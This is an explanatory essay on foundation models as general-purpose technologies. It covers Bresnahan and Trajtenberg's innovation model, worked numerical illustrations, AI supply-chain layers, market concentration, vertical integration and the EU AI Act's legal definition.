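# Foundation models as general-purpose technologies: what the comparison implies for competition and regulation

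## What a general-purpose technology is and where foundation models fit

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use as an input, that keeps improving, and that makes further invention in those industries more worthwhile. Steam power, electricity, semiconductors and the internet are the usual examples. Economists now often put foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, in the same class. A developer trains a foundation model once at high cost, and other people then adapt it to many tasks. Much of the argument about how fast AI will spread, who will profit from it and how governments should regulate it is based on that comparison.

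### Three features and the electric motor

In *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg tried to explain why whole eras of growth seem to depend on a few inventions. They pictured technology as a tree, with a handful of basic technologies at the top and many application sectors underneath, whereas many growth models of the time assumed that technical change happened at about the same rate everywhere. An application sector is an industry that buys the general technology as an input and can profit from inventions that build on it. Their definition of a general-purpose technology has three parts, all of which are illustrated by one of their examples, the electric motor.

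A general-purpose technology is widely used because it performs a generic function that many products and processes need. For the electric motor, as for the steam engine before it, that function is continuous rotary motion. The usefulness of rotary motion was far from obvious beforehand, because people sewed, polished and cut things by hand, and those jobs did not look like work for a spinning shaft. Yet electric motors' share of installed horsepower in the United States rose from under 5% around 1900 to over 80% by 1930.

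It also keeps improving. Over the same thirty years, the price of electric power fell steadily and motors became more efficient. Improvement helps the technology spread, since each fall in price can make switching profitable for more industries.

Most of the theory depends on the remaining feature, innovational complementarity, which means that advances in the general technology make invention in its uses more profitable, and inventions in its uses make advances in the general technology more profitable. Steam-powered factories transmitted power through clumsy belts and shafts, so owners had to group machines close to the engine according to how much power they drew. Small electric motors let owners put each machine where the flow of work called for it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, following the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, argue that the motor contributed far more to productivity than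 the savings on power. But those gains depended on redesigning the factories. Economists call this kind of work co-invention, in which users adapt their processes, skills and products to a new technology.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as its example of an important invention that is not a general-purpose technology. The light bulb raised output per hour as it spread, but once everyone had it, output stayed at a higher level and grew no faster than before. The paper has a separate class for inventions that improve the process of invention itself, such as the microscope. The line between that class and general-purpose technologies is blurry. For example, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg mention hybrid corn, which an earlier economist had described as a method of breeding better corn for particular places, as very close to their idea of a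 general-purpose technology.

Whether AI is a general-purpose technology is still an open question. In *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, written for the OECD, Calvino, Haerle and Liu say that early evidence suggests generative AI has considerable potential to qualify. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, still call its effect on labour productivity uncertain.

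### What a foundation model is

The term "foundation model" comes from a large group at Stanford University. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defines it as any model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. In self-supervision, the training exercises come from the data itself. For example, a program hides a word in a sentence, the model predicts it, and the program adjusts the model based on the error. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, so the training data can be enormous. Training produces the model's parameters, a very long list of numbers.

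There are two common ways to adapt a foundation model. In fine-tuning, someone continues the training on a smaller set of examples from the task. In prompting, the user describes the task in ordinary language and leaves the parameters unchanged. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that might fine-tune a model on its own treatment records. Model developers and organisations like hospitals and law firms each have something the other needs. The organisations often hold confidential data that the general model lacks, but they seldom have the computing power or expertise to build their own model, which *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) attributes to prohibitive cost.

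The Stanford group considered the name "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it did not convey that such models are unfinished. If a foundation model is only a base to build on, part of its value depends on what users build, just as part of the electric motor's value depended on factory owners. Every adapted version may also inherit the flaws of the original.

### Expensive to train, cheap to copy

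A fixed cost is one a firm pays however much it sells, and marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. For a foundation model, development is the fixed cost. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, though running the model takes some computing for each query. Vipra and Korinek add an intermediate cost for each version fine-tuned for a particular customer, which they judge to be much lower than the cost of the original training.

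Most of the fixed cost goes on finding out what to train. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. Experiments, synthetic data and other research took the rest. Final runs also took a minority of R&D computing spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, roughly 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Hardware is the largest item in the cost of developing a model, but an earlier study by the research group Epoch AI put research staff at 29–49% of the total and energy at 2–6%.

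These sums have grown quickly. The most expensive training run now costs roughly ten times what GPT-4's did in 2023, according to a chart based on Epoch AI's data in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

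High fixed costs and low marginal costs produce economies of scale, meaning the average cost per unit falls as output rises. If F is the fixed cost, c the marginal cost and q the number of queries, the average cost per query is F/q + c. Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $1 billion to develop and a tenth of a cent per query to run. One firm answering a trillion queries spends $2 billion, or 0.2 cents a query. If two firms each develop such a model and split those queries evenly, they spend $3 billion in total, or 0.3 cents a query, because both pay for the same development work.

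A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than several firms could. Vipra and Korinek think the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly. They concede that a single producer might be efficient because it avoids duplicate training, but would also gain a great deal of market power. They expect intense competition among models behind the frontier.

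There are reasons to be careful with the label even at the frontier:

- Running costs are low per query but not trivial in total. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers took less than a third of it. Less than a third of that bill could still be more than $2 billion.
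- The fixed cost comes round again with every generation of models. A developer that stops paying it falls behind, so a lead does not last the way a dam or a cable network lasts.
- A follower may not have to pay the whole of it. If most of the money goes on exploration, a firm that can see what worked elsewhere might reach a similar result for much less. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in their three companies and found the evidence inconclusive.
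- The arithmetic above assumes that both firms offer the same thing. Customers who want different things from different models get something for the second billion.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory combines two ideas, complements and externalities. Complements are goods that are worth more together, such as electric motors and machine tools, so a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision. A manufacturer who finds a better use for motors makes it more worthwhile to improve them, and better motors help every other industry that uses them. The manufacturer collects none of that wider benefit, so it invests less than would be best for everyone. The motor maker also invests too little, because it cannot capture all the gains its customers make. In their formal model, innovation on both sides is "too little,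 too late" if the two sides deal only at arm's length, through ordinary purchases.

### The AI stack

A foundation model reaches its users through several layers of suppliers, which people in the industry call the AI stack.

| Layer | What it supplies | A current firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | Nvidia |
| Cloud computing | Computing capacity for rent | Amazon Web Services |
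| Foundation models | General models for others to adapt | Anthropic |
| Applications | Products for particular jobs | GitHub, with its programming assistant Copilot |
| Distribution channels | Access to large numbers of users | Google, through its search engine |

An upstream firm supplies something that a downstream firm needs for its own AI work. Describing the supply chain as a column of layers is a simplification. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used over 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They describe a network with loops, in which a company may, for instance, invest in its own customer. One firm often sits in several layers at once. Google rents out cloud capacity, trains foundation models and offers AI to people using its web search. The map is densest around the 36 model developers from which Cen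 and colleagues started their search, and it leaves out private deals.

Overlaps between the layers probably matter more for competition than the layers themselves. An application company may buy its model from a firm that sells a rival application, and that firm may rent computers from one of its own competitors.

### Two terms that look alike

Economists often shorten "general-purpose technology" to GPT. In the names of OpenAI's models, the same letters stand for "generative pre-trained transformer", which describes how the models work rather than their economic role. The title of a 2023 paper with co-authors from OpenAI, *GPTs are GPTs*, plays on both meanings.

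The European Union's AI Act causes a more serious confusion, because it regulates a legal category called "general-purpose AI models". *General-purpose AI models*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the Act's wording, under which a model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into many other systems. The Act's *Recital 97* gives legal certainty as the reason for having a clear definition. In practice, the European Commission starts from a rule of thumb, explained in its *General FAQ*, that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The rule has exceptions for large models that turn out to be narrow and small ones that turn out to be general.

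That test has no economic criteria. A model that has just gone on sale and has no customers can meet it, and its provider then takes on duties under the Act. The economic term describes a whole technology over a long period, and whether it applies depends on the technology's effects in other industries. A model's legal status is therefore not evidence that foundation models will affect the economy as electricity did.

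### What people infer from the comparison

People draw three main inferences from the comparison, and they are not equally secure.

One implication of the comparison is that the benefits will come late and will depend on what users invest. This follows fairly directly from innovational complementarity, since factories have to change before they get the full benefit of electric motors. The implication would be weaker for AI if foundation models needed less reorganisation than motors did, or did some of the reorganising.

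Another argument is that control of a shared input gives a firm unusual market power. Vipra and Korinek worry that a model developer could extend its power into the industries that use its model. But whether a general-purpose technology gives a firm such power also depends on other facts, such as how large the fixed costs are and how easily customers can switch. Semiconductors are a general-purpose technology, yet their prices fell steeply, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg credit to competition among chip makers as well as to physics. A kilobit of memory cost over four dollars in the early 1970s and less than a cent by the time they wrote.

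The last inference is that the regulation of electricity and communications offers a pattern for AI. Vipra and Korinek suggest that the leading developers may need rules like those for public utilities, including reasonable prices and equal access. The case for price rules, at least, depends on the claim about market power, while rules on safety or reliability could have other grounds. Their suggestion also treats foundation models as infrastructure. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes "infrastructure" and "general-purpose technology" as two aspects of one phenomenon, but the semiconductor case suggests that a technology can be one without being the other.

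History alone cannot settle these questions because there are too few cases. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists seven: steam engines, the factory system, electricity, chemical engineering, semiconductors, digital technology and the internet. The last three are hardly independent of one another. Each case also had different costs, owners and laws, and comparing so few cases cannot isolate the effect of any one difference.

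Other kinds of evidence help, but each has a weakness. A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions, which may not hold for AI. A natural experiment, in which an outside event opens a technology to some firms but not others, can isolate a cause, but only for one technology at one time. Price data and surveys of AI use cover the right technology, but only its first few years. Competition authorities can demand internal documents that no researcher sees, but they look for breaches of particular laws. An inference deserves more trust when several kinds of evidence support it, because they are unlikely to share the same flaw.

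## A model of innovation in a general technology and its uses

The claim that ordinary markets produce "too little, too late" innovation in a general-purpose technology comes from a short algebraic model that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg circulated in 1992 and published in 1995. In the model, one supplier sells the general technology to many application sectors.

### How each side reacts to the other

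The model uses three quantities: the quality of the general technology (z), its price (w), and the technology level of an application sector (T). For microprocessors, z would include the number of transistors and the clock speed, and T would include the effective speed of the personal computers built with them. For a foundation model, z might be how reliably it answers hard legal questions, and T might be how well a legal research product that uses it works in a law office.

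Each application sector earns a gross payoff π(w, z, T) before paying for its own research. The payoff rises with z and falls with w. Reaching level T costs C(T), and each further step costs more than the last. The sector therefore raises T until one more step would cost as much as it brings in.

In this notation, innovational complementarity is the condition

∂²π/∂z∂T > 0.

When z rises, a further increase in T earns the sector more than before at the same cost, so the sector raises T. Its reaction function, which gives its best T for each z, therefore slopes upward. The slope is π_zT / (C″ − π_TT), where the subscripts mark derivatives. The numerator is the complementarity, and the denominator is positive because returns to research diminish. Without complementarity, a sector would still profit from a better chip but would not innovate more because of it.

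The supplier earns w − c on every unit, where c is its marginal cost, and it pays for the research that raises z. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that the complementarity also holds for demand, so a sector with a higher T increases its purchases by more when z rises. An advance in any sector then makes improving the general technology more profitable, so the supplier's reaction function slopes upward too. Raising z also brings in new sectors, and the larger market gives the supplier another reason to raise it.

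In equilibrium, nobody wants to change course given what everyone else is doing. Because both curves slope upward, they can cross more than once, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect several equilibria in most cases. In a low one, users invent little because the technology is poor, and the supplier improves it little because users invent little. Their main result is that even the best equilibrium falls short of the social optimum, so this result does not depend on the economy being stuck in a low one.

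### The vertical and horizontal externalities

The vertical externality is between the supplier and each application sector. The supplier can recover its research costs only if its price, w, is above its marginal cost, c. A sector that advances its own technology usually buys more of the input, so the markup takes part of the sector's return on inventing, and the sector invests too little. The supplier also invests too little, because its customers keep some of the benefit of its research. Patent law deals with inventors who lose part of their return to others. Here the supplier and the sectors each lose part of their return to the other, and a higher price shifts the loss from the supplier to the sectors.

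The horizontal externality runs between application sectors that may never deal with each other. A hospital and a law firm gain from each other's use of the same foundation model because each adds to the revenue that pays for improving it. For the sectors, z is a public good whose development cost they share, but a price that covers this cost also discourages users from inventing, as a tax would.

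Proposition 1 in the paper combines the two. For any price above marginal cost c, the social optimum has a higher z, a higher T in every sector, and at least as many sectors using the technology, compared with the market equilibrium. The proof can be read as starting from the optimum. At a price above c, each sector wants a slightly lower T, which reduces demand for quality, so the supplier lowers z. Sectors respond by cutting T again, some drop out, and the smaller market gives the supplier another reason to lower z.

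The proposition assumes that the supplier gains no more from a small improvement in z than the improvement is worth to all its users together. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg interpret this to mean that the supplier's share of the surplus does not grow as quality rises. They think this is more plausible than the opposite, and add that the result may hold without it, though they could not work out when. In the 1992 abstract, they wrote that there "will be" too little innovation under arm's-length dealing, but in the published version they wrote that such dealing "may result in" too little.

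### A worked illustration

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a general technology is used in ten application sectors. Its developer pays 5z² to reach quality z, and each sector pays T³/3 to reach level T. The technology then creates a surplus of z × T in each sector. The developer takes a share s of every sector's surplus instead of charging a price.

A planner would maximise total surplus, 10(zT − T³/3) − 5z². Setting the two derivatives to zero gives z = T² and z = T, so the optimum is z = T = 1, where the surplus is 5/3.

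In the market, a sector keeps (1 − s)zT and chooses T so that T² = (1 − s)z. The developer collects 10szT and chooses z = sT. If they invest at all, these two conditions give T = s(1 − s) and z = s²(1 − s).

| Developer's share s | Quality z | Users' level T | Part of the possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 10.9% |
| 2/3 | 0.148 | 0.222 | 11.0% |
| 4/5 | 0.128 | 0.16 | 6.6% |
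| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Social optimum | 1 | 1 | 100% |

An even split yields z = 1/8 and T = 1/4 and produces about 11% of the possible surplus. No other share produces more than 12%. At s = 0 the developer has no income and invests nothing, so the users have nothing to build on. At s = 1 the users earn nothing from inventing, so they don't invent, and the developer has nothing to take a share of. The size of the loss depends on the cost functions and is not an estimate for any real technology.

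The horizontal externality appears when ten more sectors adopt. With an even split, z rises from 1/8 to 1/2 and T from 1/4 to 1/2. Each of the original ten sectors then earns eight times as much as before, after research costs. The newcomers had no reason to count that gain when they decided whether to adopt. The market still reaches about 11% of the possible surplus, because the possible surplus grows as fast as the actual one.

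There is also an equilibrium with z = T = 0. With these numbers it is unstable, since any small positive z leads to the better equilibrium. A fixed cost of adoption makes the zero equilibrium much harder to leave. Suppose each sector must first spend 0.005 on retraining and new systems, about half of what it would otherwise earn at z = 1/8. Adoption is then unprofitable until z passes roughly 0.077. Below that level the developer has no customers, and so no reason to improve the technology.

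### Pricing, protection and large buyers

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg write that monopoly pricing is "not the villain" here, because they find no single price that gives both the supplier and its users enough incentive to innovate. A price equal to marginal cost gives users the right incentive and the supplier none, as in the first row of the table. A monopolist that could charge every customer exactly what the technology was worth would have the right incentive but would leave users no return on their inventions. Any price in between gives too little incentive to at least one side. Combining a usage fee with a fixed access fee can ease this conflict, at least if the supplier cannot raise the access fee after its customers have invested.

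In this model, a regulator who forced prices down to marginal cost would help users invent but would remove the revenue that pays for z, unless somebody else paid for the research. Stronger protection for the supplier would help pay for z but discourage users from inventing. Some scholars and industry advocates at the time wanted more intellectual property protection, limits on foreign competition and looser antitrust rules for semiconductor makers. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg answered that nobody could sensibly judge such measures in isolation, because the measures also change what users earn from their own investments. In the illustration, raising the developer's share from 1/2 to 4/5 lifts z slightly, from 0.125 to 0.128, but cuts total surplus by 40%, a loss that an official who looked only at the technology's quality would miss.

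*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* reaches a similar conclusion for policies aimed at the users' side. Its model has one foundation model provider and two competing firms that pay to fine-tune the model and then sell products to consumers. If a policy makes the two firms compete harder on price, each earns less from a better product and may spend less on fine-tuning. Such a policy helps consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Computing subsidies help consumers only when those costs are low, while policies that increase competition on quality help in every case. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg leave out competition within an application sector by assuming that whatever is good for the sector is equally good for society. The newer model's results suggest that this simplification leaves out effects that matter for policy.

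Two of the remedies that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg discuss do not change the price. One is a large and demanding early buyer. People often credit the US Defense Department with building much of the American microelectronics industry through its purchases in the 1950s and 1960s. The size of those purchases mattered, but so did the department's willingness to pay highly for components well beyond what manufacturers could then make, and to take on some of the risk by promising to buy. Better components then became available to everyone else. The Bell telephone system and IBM, both private, played the same part in microelectronics. Railways and steamships did so for materials in the nineteenth century, because they needed steel rails and boilers that could contain steam. On this reading, the buyer matters because it has unusual needs and is willing to pay to meet them, whether or not it is a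 government.

In the illustration with a fixed cost of adoption, such a buyer could matter even if it later left the market. If it paid for the work that brought z to 0.08, all ten sectors would find adoption worthwhile, and z would rise to 0.125 without further help. This would move the economy from the bad equilibrium to the better one, but even the better one achieves only a small part of the possible surplus. The technology the buyer pays for must also be useful to others, and technology built to military or railway specifications may not be.

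The other remedy is a technology contract, in which the supplier and a user commit to particular levels of z and T. In the illustration with an even split, suppose the developer and one sector sign a contract that maximises their joint profit. Quality rises from 0.125 to about 0.175, and the partner's T rises from 0.25 to 0.42. T also rises to about 0.30 in the nine sectors that did not sign, and they earn about 65% more than before. Because sectors gain without signing, each would prefer that another negotiate the contract, which makes contracts difficult to rely on. Courts may also struggle to enforce a promise to innovate.

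Dominant firms sometimes did this job informally. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg give the examples of IBM in computing and AT&T in telecommunications, which could each guide their own technology and encourage others to develop things that worked with it. When competition weakened that role, firms turned to alliances, standards bodies and consortia, which the two economists thought probably captured much less of the benefit. Losing some of that benefit is a real drawback of breaking up or opening a market, though the model does not measure it against lower prices or a wider range of suppliers.

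### Planning without knowing the other side's plans

In the basic model everyone chooses once. In the paper's dynamic version, which uses a framework from the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, the two sides take turns. The supplier brings out a new generation, the users develop products for it, the supplier responds with its next generation, and so on. Each step takes time τ.

How much the two sides improve their technology depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. If δ = 0, each firm ignores what the other side will do next, and the process ends at the equilibrium of the basic model. With a higher δ, a chip maker considers that better chips will lead to better computers, which will later raise its sales. It therefore invests more at every step, and so do its customers.

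Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also use δ to measure how well each side can forecast the other's technology. Computer makers in 1991 knew that Intel planned its next processor for late 1992, with about two million transistors and at least twice the performance of the previous one. They could start designing around it but had to leave some of the work until they had the chip. If a fraction θ of development has to wait, the effective period shrinks to θτ, and the discount factor becomes e^(−rθτ), where r is the interest rate. If the two sides deal at arm's length and don't exchange plans, θ = 1. Intel also learned from the computer makers. It made circuits for personal computers that were unprofitable as chips, partly to find out what to build into its next processor.

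The direction of this effect is convincing, but its size is unclear. At an interest rate of 10% and with two-year generations, the discount factor δ is about 0.82 when the two sides exchange no plans, and halving θ raises it only to about 0.90. Since neither value is near zero, ignorance of the other side's plans does great harm only if most of that harm comes from uncertainty, which the model doesn't include explicitly. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg acknowledge that using δ in this way is a shortcut.

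They also derived testable predictions. A dollar of research in the general technology should yield more in total than a dollar in any one application sector. The extra return from advancing the technology and its applications together should be largest early in the technology's era and shrink towards its end. They proposed a regression to test this but did not estimate it, and they noted that it would be hard to identify all the application sectors and their research spending.

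The model does not require national productivity to slump and then surge. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey trace that prediction to the first generation of theories that followed the model, which economists designed to produce this pattern. More recent theories allow for different effects on the whole economy. Bekar and colleagues also agree with historians who reject "rotary motion" as the steam engine's generic function, since early engines moved back and forth. That correction weakens the steam engine example more than the model, which requires only that many sectors buy a common input.

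### How well foundation models fit

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, users must invent something before they get the full value of the technology they buy. Bresnahan made the same point about computing in *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge* (2002), where he thought computing had little value unless people invented useful applications for it. He takes a similar view of AI in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), where he describes the early commercial uses as narrow but extremely profitable and argues that AI will need further innovations to become a general-purpose technology across many sectors.

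Some customers of a foundation model do not innovate, though. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023) analyse this in *Fine-Tuning Games*, where a developer builds a general model and specialists may improve it for their own fields. The two sides agree on how to split the revenue before either invests. The specialists fall into three groups: contributors improve the model before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers stay out. Free-riders add to the developer's market but do not innovate, so a better general model does not lead to further innovation in their fields.

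Laufer and colleagues also find that a developer with complete power over the terms may choose to share revenue. In the simplest version of their model, if a specialist can improve the product at half the developer's cost, the developer does best by keeping two thirds of the revenue. If the specialist's costs are at least as high as the developer's, the developer keeps everything and the product still gets made. In the illustration above, keeping everything left both sides with nothing, because the two contributions multiply and neither is worth anything without the other. In Laufer and colleagues' simplest version, the contributions add up, so the general model is worth something by itself.

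Which of these versions is more accurate probably depends on the use. A model that drafts emails is valuable without any work by the customer, whereas a hospital may have to reorganise its records and routines before it benefits from a model. If models come to do more of this adapting, the additive version will describe more of the market, and the argument for protecting users' returns will weaken.

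The assumption that everyone chooses at once also fits poorly, because a developer usually trains its model before customers build products with it. In the illustration with an even split, a developer that moves first and anticipates its customers' response chooses z = 0.28 instead of 0.125, and total surplus rises from 11% to 29% of the maximum. Much of the apparent failure in the basic model therefore comes from this assumption, although total surplus remains far below the maximum without it.

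Several companies produce foundation models, whereas Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assumed a single producer of the general technology in order to concentrate on relations between the supplier and its users. In October 2026, *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) counted Muse Wonder as Meta's first frontier model, alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days after releasing it, Meta published the weights of another large model for anyone to download. Patience argues that open-weight models limit what other developers can charge even if few customers switch to them. Bekar and colleagues count the lack of close substitutes among the defining features of a general-purpose technology, but this criterion applies to the technology as a whole, so foundation models could meet it even if any one model has several close substitutes.

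Competition of this kind lowers the developer's share s, which helps users invent but leaves less money for the next model. The market moves to a different row of the table, but the two incentives still conflict. Meta's behaviour is harder to explain, since a developer with s = 0 should invest nothing, and Patience says that Meta makes no money directly from either model. A company may have other reasons to pay for z, such as using the model in its own products, but the basic innovation model does not include them.

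In the model, the supplier also stays out of its customers' markets, and foundation models depart from the model most clearly on this point. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, drawing on reporting by The Information, describes how Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code overtook two rivals in revenue: Cursor, whose maker is an Anthropic customer, and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Anthropic also invited the design companies Figma and Canva to be launch partners for Claude Design, but shortly before release it expanded the product to compete with theirs, and Figma withdrew. OpenAI competes with many of its own customers through its coding product, Codex. According to Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups from “time to time”* (2026), Anthropic has said it may compete with such startups in "select categories".

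Entry has some of the good effects of a technology contract. A developer that makes its own programming tool collects the full gain from fitting model and tool together, and a better model helps every other sector. The developer may also learn what customers need, as Intel did from its circuits. But entry harms outside firms that expect to lose their business. If each sector in the illustration expects a one in five chance of losing its entire return, it acts as though its share were 0.4 instead of 0.5. Even with the developer's incentives unchanged, T falls from 0.25 to 0.20 and z from 0.125 to 0.10 before any entry occurs.

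Customers can also defend themselves in ways that waste effort. A Chinese news report from August 2026, 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, says that Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey had begun training their own models. Some of the money they spend on training would otherwise have gone into better products for programmers and lawyers. The dynamic version of the model implies that firms should share their plans, but fear of entry makes this harder, because a customer that tells its supplier what it intends to build may be informing a competitor.

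Entry also weakens the assumption behind Proposition 1. If a better model does work that customers' products used to do, the developer's share of the surplus rises with z. If that share starts at one half, it would have to rise by more than 1% for each 1% improvement in quality for the developer to gain more from the improvement than everyone combined. In a sector where that happened, the developer could have reason to spend too much on its model instead of too little.

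## Models of market power over a general technology

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assumed that one firm sells the general technology. Economists who study foundation models have to ask whether the market will end up that way, and how a dominant supplier would affect the firms and workers who depend on it. Vipra and Korinek have already softened their view on concentration. They first circulated their paper in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. In an April 2024 conference version, they wrote that the market for the most capable models "will have a tendency towards concentration". By November 2024, 16 developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revision of the same paper, Korinek and Vipra (2024) wrote only that economies of scale and scope "may create" such a tendency.

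### Costs and the number of suppliers

Foundation models have economies of scope as well as economies of scale. One firm can serve several fields more cheaply than separate firms could, because it pays for the main training only once.

Suppose that training costs $1 billion and fine-tuning for one field costs $20 million. The average cost per field, before any running costs, then falls quickly:

| Fields served | Total cost | Average cost per field |
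|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.02 billion | $1.02 billion |
| 10 | $1.2 billion | $120 million |
| 100 | $3 billion | $30 million |

Ten specialists that each trained a model from scratch would spend $10.2 billion on what one developer could do for $1.2 billion. But they could instead license the same base model and do only the fine-tuning themselves. Economies of scope are therefore a reason to expect few base models, but not few firms selling legal or medical products.

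The number of base models that can survive depends on the fixed cost relative to the size of the market. Suppose that developers together earn $10 billion a year after paying to run their models, and that each must spend $1 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support ten developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples every year while earnings only double, the market can support six developers after one year, four after two and two after three. If earnings quadruple instead, it can support more each year. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems roughly tripled each year over about fifteen years, but they consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster in the future. Their case for natural monopoly depends on which rises faster, so high training costs alone are not enough to establish it.

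Scarce inputs add to an entrant's costs. Skilled researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing capacity and good colleagues, so a new firm often has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. High-quality public text is running short, which favours companies that own large private collections. Developers can now generate some of their training data with other models, which eases the shortage but raises their computing costs.

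### Whether the market will tip

A market tips when one firm's lead brings it advantages that widen the lead, until most rivals give up. Several digital platform markets tipped. The hope of monopoly profits drew in many firms, which lost money for years. Most of them then failed or sold out, and the survivors earned the monopoly profits.

Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that foundation models might be at an early stage of this process. The leading models were close substitutes, and developers seemed to be charging little more than the cost of running them. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which each seller has a reason to undercut the others until the price barely covers the cost of one more sale. Customers benefit, but no developer recovers the cost of training. Low prices are weak evidence that a market will stay competitive, because firms also charge them when they are trying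 to outlast their rivals.

Four kinds of increasing returns helped the platform markets tip: economies of scale, economies of scope, network effects and inertia. Foundation models have economies of scale and scope that are at least as large. Their network effects, by which a service becomes more useful as more people join it, are much weaker, since one ChatGPT user gains little directly from another. Inertia matters in both cases. A flat monthly subscription strengthens it, because a customer who already pays for one service must pay a second full fee to try another. Aggregators that offer several models for a single fee weaken it, as do common technical standards that let a business swap one model for another.

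The remaining force is user data, which can help a developer improve its model and so attract more users. Whether this protects a leader depends on how quickly extra data loses its value. If errors fall with the square root of the amount of data, for example, a firm with a hundred times its rival's data needs about a thousand times as much new data to reduce its error by the same amount, and a leader seldom has a thousand times as many users. Korinek and Vipra cite a similar result by the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if returns diminish fast enough. They also doubt that user data is the main source of better models.

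However, "data" covers several things. Gans, in *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, distinguishes the markets for training data, input data (the information a model needs about a particular case), and AI predictions. A developer that can easily replace its training data might still be unable to serve hospitals if another company controls access to patients' records. The claim that data is no barrier to entry could therefore hold for training data but not for input data.

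Foundation models also have a source of increasing returns that platforms lacked. They help to write the software and run the research that produce their successors, so a developer with a better internal model may build the next one faster. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could let a leader pull away from its rivals if further progress does not become harder too quickly. The outcome depends mostly on that condition. If a developer whose model is twice as good makes progress more than twice as fast, its relative lead grows. If it progresses only one and a half times as fast, its relative lead shrinks, although the absolute gap still widens for a while. Rivals may also learn from published research, from staff who change jobs, or from using the leader's released products, but a leader can partly block each of these channels by keeping its best model and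 its methods to itself.

### Owning several layers of the stack

A company with market power in one layer of the AI stack can expand into another by acquiring a business there or building its own. A cloud provider that sells its own models could deny computing capacity to rival developers, and a developer that sells applications could give rival applications worse models or later access to new ones. Economists call this foreclosure. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4. This may have been ordinary testing with partners, but it put those three companies' competitors at a disadvantage for a time.

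Integration can also lower prices, by removing one of two markups. Suppose that demand for an AI product is 100 − p, where p is its price, and that there are no running costs. If one monopolist sells the model and another sells the application, the first does best by charging the second 50 per unit, and the second does best by adding 25, so customers pay 75 per unit and buy 25 units. If the two merge, they do best by charging 50 and selling 50 units. The price falls by a third, and combined profit rises from 1,875 to 2,500.

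This benefit depends on there being little competition among applications. If rival application firms compete so hard that they add no markup, customers already pay 50 before the merger, so there is no second markup to remove, but the merger can still harm those rivals. A merger between a model developer and an application firm therefore deserves most suspicion where the application market was already competitive. Korinek and Vipra recommend that authorities examine exclusive contracts and investments as well as mergers, since a cloud company can gain a great deal of influence over a developer without buying it.

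### Complementary assets

In 1986 the economist David Teece argued that an inventor's profits depend on how easily others can copy the invention and on who controls the complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to sell it. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025), in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply this framework to generative AI. They expect that developers will not be able to prevent copying for long, but that large incumbents will control enough complementary assets to keep the market for foundation models concentrated.

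Patents give developers little protection. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and much AI research is too abstract to patent. Secrecy works better for now. Developers can hide a model's parameters and training data, and people learn some of the skill of training mainly by working with those who have it. But engineers change employers, and files leak. In March 2023, someone posted the parameters of Meta's Llama model online about a week after Meta began taking requests for access. By the end of that year, 30% of the language models introduced by start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants.

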